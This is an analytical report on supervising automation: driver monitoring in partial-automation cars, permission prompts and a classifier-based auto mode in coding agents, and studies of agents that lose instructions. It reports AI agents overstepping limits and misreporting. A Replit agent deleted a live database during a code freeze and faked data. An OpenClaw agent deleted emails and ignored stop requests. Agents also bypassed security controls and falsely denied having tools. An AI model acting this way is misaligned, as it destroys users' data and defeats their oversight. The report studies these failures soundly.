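The evidence is thinner than it looks in the table. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. Group A's rise in overall distraction was not statistically significant. Its rise in hands-off driving was statistically significant, but the share of time only went from 0.5% to 6.2%.

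Group C does not fit the gradual pattern, because its members were distracted almost a third of the time from the start. They drove more on highways and had newer software than groups A and B. The researchers had also taught groups A and B largely about the system's limits, whereas they emphasized its benefits to group C and demonstrated it first. Because all these things differed at once, nobody can tell whether the training explains the difference in distraction.

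A companion study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. As the weeks passed, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. The researchers coded only the periods around the car's attention reminders, so the result does not cover the rest of the driving.

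The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety measured drivers' workload on the road, using a test of how they respond to signals while driving, and found that it was higher under Level 2 automation than without it. The Foundation suggests that drivers may pay more attention when the automation is on. Workload also changed after six to eight weeks of practice, by an amount that depended on the type of road. People in an experiment know they are being assessed, which could make them more careful than they are on an ordinary commute. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that automation makes every driver inattentive.

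### Names or experience

Most likely, a system's name affects what new drivers expect, and the car's performance matters more after that. The name alone can't explain why the same people become less attentive over a month, since it doesn't change, and users of Pilot Assist became distracted despite its modest name. But experience can't easily explain the telephone survey's results, since most people in it were presumably guessing about systems they had never driven.

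A car's good performance can mislead drivers because serious failures are rare. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a Level 2 car would crash badly once every 10,000 miles if nobody intervened, which would make it far too dangerous to leave unsupervised. The 14 Tesla drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or about 860 each. At the invented rate, a driver would have about a 92% chance of covering that distance without once needing to prevent a bad crash. He might reasonably feel that he had tested the car, but he would still be wrong about how safe it was. In the model given earlier, his estimate of the chance of harm, *h*, would be too low. This mistake is easier to make with a better system, because the driver goes longer without seeing a failure.

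This explanation also has a problem. Many of the regular users in the 2022 survey said they had been forced to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. The automation had not always been reliable for them, yet many were still comfortable. Perhaps, having caught one error, they concluded that they would catch the next. Some drivers probably also know that the car needs watching and look at their phones anyway, as people do in cars with no automation.

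### The safety regulator and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto safety regulator, examined 956 reported crashes in an investigation that ended in April 2024. It set aside 489 for reasons such as Autopilot being off, another driver being at fault or the data being insufficient. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

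In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet surfaces. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. These 111 crashes are more like Asiana 214 than like a crash in which the driver was watching a film, because the driver's own input changed what the automation was doing. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

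NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In its summary, the agency said that Autopilot encouraged confidence because it was easy to switch on and had a lot of control over the car, while the measures for keeping drivers engaged were weak. The summary did not blame the name. These conclusions support the explanation from performance and design, although NHTSA mostly inferred drivers' expectations from crashes and vehicle tests.

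Tesla had already filed a recall in December 2023, covering about 2 million vehicles. In the filing, it acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", which goes further than its usual position that drivers must pay attention. The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, the update included suspending drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

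NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the update by January 2026. It is less clear whether the update works. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into the remedy, citing 20 crashes after the update and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. A driver who thinks the car needs no supervision is unlikely to opt in to more of it. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result from the second investigation.

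In October 2025 the agency opened a probe into FSD, covering 2.9 million vehicles, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. A separate probe concerns whether FSD fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded that probe to an "engineering analysis", a stage that typically comes before a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

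### The Benavides verdict and the California case

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. While he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami awarded $243 million in damages against Tesla, $43 million compensatory and $200 million punitive (Electrek, 2026).

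Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame. In its motion against the verdict, it also said that references at trial to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief in the pending appeal. They argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive.

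The verdict settles, for now, who pays, but it is weaker evidence of what McGee believed. People also reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars, so doing so doesn't by itself show that McGee thought the car would handle the intersection.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 it adopted an administrative law judge's decision that the names were misleading and violated state law. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, the DMV said the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla's advertisements ran and still cannot.

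The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses for 30 days. The California DMV instead gave the company 60 days to act, and confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. It had also discontinued the Autopilot product in the United States in January, according to Electrek (2026).

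The DMV had to show that the names misled buyers, which is easier than showing that they made drivers inattentive. Tesla dropped a name at about the same time as it withdrew the product, so a later change in drivers' attention would be hard to attribute to the name.

### What driver monitoring can do

Better names might correct some drivers' beliefs before the first drive, and driver monitoring is for those whose beliefs stay wrong. The car checks for signs of attention, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze, and reacts when they are missing. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues point out that no system on the market can tell what a driver is thinking.

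The Teslas in the study used a sensor to detect turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, the car displayed an instruction to apply some and flashed a blue light, then sounded tones. If the driver still didn't respond, the car sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked Autosteer for the rest of the drive.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers quickly learned to wait for the reminder, nudge the wheel and go back to what they were doing. About half of the alerts came while a driver already had a hand on the wheel, which probably made drivers less likely to associate the alerts with watching the road.

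Drivers thus did what the system measured, but hands on the wheel are a poor guide to attention. In the last two weeks, drivers in Volvo group B never took both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist, yet they were busy with something else for a quarter of the time they used it. NHTSA had seen the same problem in crashes, some of them with emergency vehicles that had been visible for an average of eight seconds. The Drive describes 11 crashes in which the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before impact.

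Cameras are better because they can check whether the driver is facing the road. Tesla began using one for Autopilot in 2021. But cameras can't establish that the driver is ready to brake. The Asiana pilots were facing their speed display and still missed the drop in speed.

A lockout works regardless of what the driver believes, because it makes the system unavailable. It may not teach drivers much, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts in the Tesla study, but that driver had to steer for the rest of each of those drives. Owners seem willing to accept lockouts. Most of those in the 2022 survey said lockouts would make them feel safer once they understood the purpose.

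This assumes that the monitoring works on the road. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos collected by NBC News that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is, and a driver who nods off has not necessarily decided that the car can handle the driving. But they suggest that the safeguards can fail to wake a driver promptly. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the cabin camera covered, or with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses to interfere with it. FSD had already been approved in Europe, based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

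## Permission prompts in coding agents

Users approve nearly every permission request from a coding agent, and in a trial with more than a thousand testers, most approved a plainly dangerous command. Permission prompts therefore provide weaker supervision than they appear to. They look much firmer than driver monitoring, which can only estimate attention from the steering wheel or a camera, because the agent can stop and wait for the user's answer.

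### What a prompt asks

Anthropic's Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer, where it can edit files, run commands and use the network. In Manual mode, the default until August 2026, it asks for permission before most of these actions, but it can read the project's files without asking.

Anthropic's documentation includes a typical Claude Code permission prompt. It has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and a notice that the command requires approval. The user has four choices: yes; yes, and don't ask again for such commands; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. The user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. If they refuse without a comment, Claude Code usually stops and waits.

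The user is an approver on the Feng scale, since the command won't run until somebody picks yes. This makes it easy to conclude that a human decides each step, but the prompt shows a command, and the user needs to judge its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine and runs whatever code the script contains. The paper collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall under both).

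According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Salerno and colleagues note that a developer must judge both what the operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. A one-line command helps somewhat with the first judgment but hardly at all with the second.

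Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command also saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. In the example, the rule covers any command that begins with "npm test". A programmer who chooses this option to get rid of an interruption may well have forgotten the rule three months later, and the status bar will still show "manual mode on".

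### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex and review plans more carefully.

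That is probably right about the prompts, but the comparison is too favorable to plans. Programmers have opinions about how to do the work, so a plan gives them more to disagree with than a request to run the tests. The button for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so users often reject a plan simply to edit it. Experiments on plan review address the separate question of whether users would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

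Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they get. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. About 62% had either used bypass mode, which switches the prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

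*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that, of 16 agent users asked about their habits, three said they read permission prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away.

An agent that asks for permission can have more autonomy in practice than its user has formally granted, as it did with the programmer in the earlier example who approved forty commands unread. Someone who starts a session in bypass mode presumably knows how much autonomy they have granted, since one of the flags for it is called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Someone who approves every prompt unread is more likely to be mistaken about the agent's autonomy, because each click feels like a decision. This is an inference, because Anthropic's figures cover clicks and settings, and nobody asked these users what they believed.

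### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are dangerous (an invented figure). A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 100, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A user who approves 97% refuses 3,000 prompts, thirty times as many.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether a user reviews commands carefully. For example, two users might each be asked to approve 100,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, and each refuse 3,000. The first refuses all 100 dangerous commands and 2,900 that were harmless but unhelpful. The second refuses commands at random, so they catch about 3 of the dangerous ones and approve about 97 that could do real damage. Telling these users apart requires testing how they respond to a dangerous command.

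### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this in tests it published in August 2026. It wanted to compare people against auto mode, a setting that replaces most prompts with a classifier. The classifier is a second AI model that reviews an action before it runs and can block it.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior was under test. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

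The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so 137 commands were blocked by both.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
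| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Having every tester review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the people who get through 50 prompts may include more who approved quickly from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even when they had seen few prompts.

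At these rates, people would let through about 86 of the 100 dangerous commands in the earlier example, and the classifier would let through 11. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, it would block about 400 of the 99,900 safe commands, or more than four for each dangerous command caught. These false alarms would disrupt work less than they would with a human reviewer, because a blocked agent normally looks for another way to do the job instead of interrupting anyone.

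### How much weight the trial can bear

Anthropic commissioned the trial of its own product and published the result in the post that announced auto mode as the default. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. His main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

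The testers also weren't working on their own projects. They had no files to lose and no colleagues to answer to, so they risked nothing by approving a strange command. A developer connected to a company's live database has far more reason to read it first. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of such commands that developers catch at work. But even if developers caught them at four times the testers' rate, they would catch only 54%.

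The classifier's score is also open to doubt because the commands in the trial were clearly dangerous. The March post reports a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the cases it missed, it recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without saying anything about overwriting the shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation from April 2026, used tasks deliberately ambiguous about how far the user's permission went. It found a miss rate well above 17%, in part because auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project without consulting the classifier.

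Anthropic's March post describes the classifier as "arguably a regression" for anyone who really does review every action, and its August post still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The trial is a fair comparison between the classifier and people's actual behavior when they click through a session.

### Players who expected threats

People catch many more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game warned players about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Across more than 40,000 runs, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's trial.

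Expectation can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because players had also chosen to play, had no work of their own to finish and saw different commands. Their vigilance also led to false alarms. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked "rm -rf dist/", a common way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time. In a real session, where nearly every command is safe, someone that suspicious would get little done and would probably relax before long.

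The game also tested whether more information helps. Three of its threats were commands with harmless-looking names, such as "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. The log above the prompt showed that the "analyze" script sent data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved it anyway. Players missed these three threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Better prompts would help people who read them, but many players evidently didn't read the log.

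### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for auto mode sessions, and manual sessions had a higher rate at every level of severity.

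These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so a difference in flagging alone could produce the gap. If each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, with the extra flags for minor matters, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their mode at the time, so people in auto mode may have had different projects, newer models or more skill.

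A session can count as "manual" even if nobody saw the harmful action before it ran. Half of command-line users have rules that let some commands run without asking, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have triggered a prompt. If so, the comparison reflects people's judgment less than it seems to, and is better evidence of how little of the agent's activity they are shown, even in a mode called "manual". The figures fit Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than relying on users' ordinary responses to prompts, but the trial is stronger evidence for it.

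### Better supervision, or less of it

In the usage study described earlier, experienced users ran Claude Code on full auto-approval about twice as often as newcomers and also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift toward active monitoring, but experienced users may instead be supervising less and interrupting more for some other reason.

Several other causes are possible, and Anthropic mentions two of them in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone watches. The default settings also pushed newcomers toward approving each step, so part of the change may reflect the product's design. Interruptions should also rise once users turn the prompts off, because they can no longer refuse a command at the prompt and have to interrupt instead.

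Besides the corrections and complaints about slowness already described, users interrupted the agent for reasons that didn't involve catching a mistake. In 7% of interruptions, users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about the requirements. The study reports auto-approval and interruption as separate averages, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who have turned the prompts off.

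Counting interventions is a poor way to measure supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Since interventions fell as the work improved, a rise in interventions elsewhere doesn't necessarily mean better oversight.

On balance, the figures fit a change in how people supervise better than an increase in how much they supervise. If approving each step catches as few dangerous commands as it did in the trial, an experienced user loses little by dropping it and may gain something by watching the work as a whole. But watching requires the user to be present, and few people will sit through 45 minutes of an agent's work in case it goes wrong. While the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over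 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

By May 2026 Anthropic itself was more cautious, and *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that supervising by interruption "too is fallible", because the user must be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent drifts off course. That gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once. Anthropic has more confidence in limiting what an agent can reach. Running Claude Code in a sandbox, which confines its file changes to the project and blocks network access by default, cut the number of prompts by 84%. A sandbox works even when the user is not paying attention or is wrong about what the agent will do.

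### Auto mode becomes the default

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that on August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those who use the model through cloud providers initially kept the old default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan.

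In auto mode, Claude Code can usually read files and edit those within the project without review. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that approves or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check errs toward blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

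According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Those questions were one of the few things that made a user think about the direction of the work. A user who switches from Manual to auto mode therefore loses most permission requests and probably some requests for guidance.

Users who never chose auto mode may think that the agent still asks before it acts. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have surveyed them, but it is plausible given how the change was introduced. In a terminal, Claude Code shows a notice once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode by default. After that, the sign is a status bar label, "auto mode on", which a newcomer could easily read as a description of agents in general. The absence of prompts is also a weak clue, because Claude Code never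 asked before every action. A user who sees no prompts for ten minutes may assume that nothing the agent did needed permission.

Regular users are less likely to be wrong about this, because someone who used to approve dozens of commands a day will notice when the prompts stop. Users who had set a different default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch, and a downloaded project can't turn on auto mode through its own settings. Even so, people get used to the change quickly. In a conversation Willison published in July 2026, the Anthropic developer Thariq Shihipar said of the old prompts, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow."

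The extension to other Claude apps in October matters more for users' beliefs about autonomy, because many people who use those apps aren't programmers. Anthropic said in its May post that the typical user of Cowork, its agent for office work, can't be expected to judge shell commands. That is a good reason not to ask them, but it also means that many of them have no clear idea what "auto" permits or what the agent would otherwise have asked.

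The harm from such a mistake depends on what safeguard, if any, replaces the prompts. In the earlier model of when a user looks, someone who believes that the agent always asks has no reason to check on it. If the prompts are off and nothing replaces them, that user is exposed to every harmful action. If the classifier is running, it blocks most of the clearly dangerous ones, so the same false belief does less damage. The remaining risk is largely in ambiguous cases, where the classifier has to infer the user's intent and the user expects to be asked but isn't.

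A user who checks the label can still be misled. Before version 2.1.202, someone who followed a session on their own computer through the Claude website or mobile app could see the wrong permission mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the error affected only the label, and prompts still followed the real mode. The company has since fixed this for every mode except bypass, which has the fewest checks. If somebody switches such a session into bypass mode from the terminal, the label in the app doesn't change.

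Switching from Auto mode back to Manual may not restore every permission prompt. Auto mode suspends a user's broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to Manual, perhaps to watch delicate work more closely, so Python programs can then run without a prompt or a classifier check.

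## Agents that acted when their users expected to be asked

Many people tell an agent in ordinary words to ask first and assume that it will, which is a weaker safeguard than a permission prompt. If it doesn't ask, they have underestimated its initiative. Two users clearly instructed their agents to ask first, lost data anyway, and publicly described what happened.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes him calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. A day later he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

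Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to the account on his community's site, SaaStr, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

Replit did not block the agent from doing what Lemkin had told it not to do. The agent had direct access to the live database while developing the app, and according to SaaStr, the platform had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's team also had not realized that testing and live use shared a single database.

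He noticed that the database was gone only when he came back to the project, too late to interrupt the deletion. In his first post about the loss, he wondered whether Replit had deleted it "between my last session and now".

When Lemkin then questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorized commands and had panicked when database queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025). This explanation, which many accounts of the incident repeat, is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not that answer is true, and in the same conversation this agent got a simpler matter wrong, telling Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the deletion itself.

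Lemkin gave the agent the same warning eleven times, so he probably doubted that once was enough. He seems to have thought that the agent needed firmer instructions, when the real problem was what it had access to. By July 20 he had changed his mind and posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in such apps. Seconds later, he wrote, the agent broke the freeze again. His belief was now correct, but it gave him no new way to control the agent other than not using it.

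### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue had better grounds for trust. She is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she studies how AI systems end up doing things people don't want. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can run commands, edit files and send messages. It had handled a small "toy" inbox well for weeks.

In February 2026, Meta's safety director gave an OpenClaw agent access to her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

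Yue noticed while it was happening. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* recounts that she repeatedly messaged the agent from her phone telling it to stop, but it did not stop. She then ran to the computer and ended every process the agent was using. Unlike the Lion Air crew fighting MCAS, she knew how to shut the system off, but she had to reach the computer to do it.

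She called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, asks what hope the rest of us have if someone in her position struggles with agents. But her expertise may not have helped much here, because she had no sign that her instruction had stopped working.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. She wasn't sure this was the full explanation. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

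### How an instruction gets lost

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the software around the model has it summarize the work so far and then replaces the original text with the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out "wait until I tell you", the agent carries on as though the user had never written it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an experiment based on Yue's case. They asked an agent built on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. After compaction, they sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. The counts can be separated by whether the summary kept the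 instruction to wait.

| Instruction in the summary? | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Losing the instruction therefore accounts for most of the deletions, which supports Yue's explanation without proving it. But when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The model may have treated "continue" as approval.

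In wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept an average of only 17% of such constraints. Far more survived in short sessions, around 90% in one set of tool-use sessions. People who first try an agent on something small may therefore not see the problem. According to Yue, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, so weeks on the toy inbox had probably never tested the step that failed.

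More capable models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave several leading models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

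Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover much of what it loses about the task by rereading its own files, but a rule given in conversation may exist nowhere else. Because the agent keeps making progress on the task, a user who judges it by its work has no reason to suspect that it has lost the rules.

### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction to an agent is part of the text from which the model generates its next action. Models usually follow instructions, but an instruction can drop out of that text or conflict with another, or the model can give it less weight than finishing the task. If the model then generates a command to delete something, the instruction will not stop it from running.

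An enforced limit is a check outside the model. If the agent's connection to an email account allows reading but not deleting, a delete command fails regardless of what the model remembers or misunderstands. Similarly, when Yue tried to stop the agent, her phone messages only gave the model more text to interpret, while ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model's response.

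Users can easily confuse an agent that obeys an instruction with one that cannot do otherwise, because both look the same. Yue's toy inbox would have looked the same during those weeks if the agent had had a read-only connection.

The two incidents led to different kinds of fixes. Replit enforced a limit by separating development databases from live ones and blocking the agent's access to the live ones by default. It also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any, although SaaStr doubted that this would be a true code freeze. OpenClaw's agent apologized to Yue and said it had saved a rule to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." The rule might survive when the conversation is summarized, but it is still an instruction, and the agent would be able to delete emails despite it.

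Better handling of instructions helps. Wang and colleagues built a tool that stores constraints separately and adds them back after each compaction. It kept over 90% of them, and in tests that asked a model to choose between two responses, the model picked the compliant one at least 93% of the time. That would be very good for a preference about writing style, but it isn't reliable enough to protect a company's only copy of its customer records.

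Enforced limits are also inconvenient. An agent with read-only access can't delete emails its user wants deleted, so the user has to delete them or grant more access at the right moment. This is a large part of why people give an agent full access and tell it to be careful.

### Complaints about agents on Reddit

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find posts about agents that had handled a task in a way the user did not expect. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted the failures into 23 categories.

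"Autonomy boundary failures" made up 15.7% of the instances. Most often, agents did work outside the task (7.5% of all instances). They took consequential actions without asking in 4.2% and asked needlessly in 1.2%. In the rest of these failures, they bypassed security controls, stepped outside an assigned role or handed too much to other agents. Ignoring an explicit instruction is a separate category, at 13.0%, and one of its examples is an agent told to "ask before editing", so some cases like Yue's may fall outside the 15.7%.

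These figures are shares of complaints and don't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters' agents completed without incident. People are also more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a needless question, so the figures can't show that agents act too freely more often than they ask unnecessary questions. Most of the communities were about coding or running models at home. The language model that sorted the posts was set to avoid false alarms, and it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

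Mittal and colleagues compared each failure's share of the Reddit instances with results from a July and August 2026 survey of 73 experienced users. Each user read short scenarios of five failures and reported whether they had experienced them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many of the surveyed users had experienced it. For instance, excessive flattery and apology accounted for 1.3% of the Reddit instances, but 13 of the 16 users asked about this failure had experienced it.

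The same users rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious failures as less easy to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Acting without asking and bypassing security controls were among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. In one scenario where an agent bypassed security controls, it was confined to a single folder but changed the permissions on a file outside that folder so that it could write to the file.

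If the users are right, they are least likely to notice the failures they most need to catch. But they were rating scenarios, and nobody tested what they would notice in practice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it, so rare failures might seem worse and harder to notice simply because few of the raters had experienced them. People also can't report failures they never noticed.

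### Agents' false accounts of their own abilities

Users who aren't sure what an agent can do may ask it, but an agent's account of its own tools can be wrong. One Reddit user in the collection reported, "It said 'I can't email anyone.' It had a Gmail connector." Mittal and colleagues classify this as misrepresenting the agent's tools, a category that made up 3.1% of the failure instances.

The survey participants rated this among the least serious failures, at 1.83 out of 5, presumably because they pictured the inconvenience of sending the email themselves. The false belief it leaves behind could matter more, because a user who thinks an agent cannot send email has no reason to check the outbox or to tell the agent not to send anything. But the connector still works, and a later request might well lead the agent to use it.

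In one of the survey's scenarios, which the researchers based on real posts, an assistant connected to a calendar tells its user that it can view events but not create them, and repeats this when challenged. A few messages later, it creates the event and confirms that it has sent the invitation.

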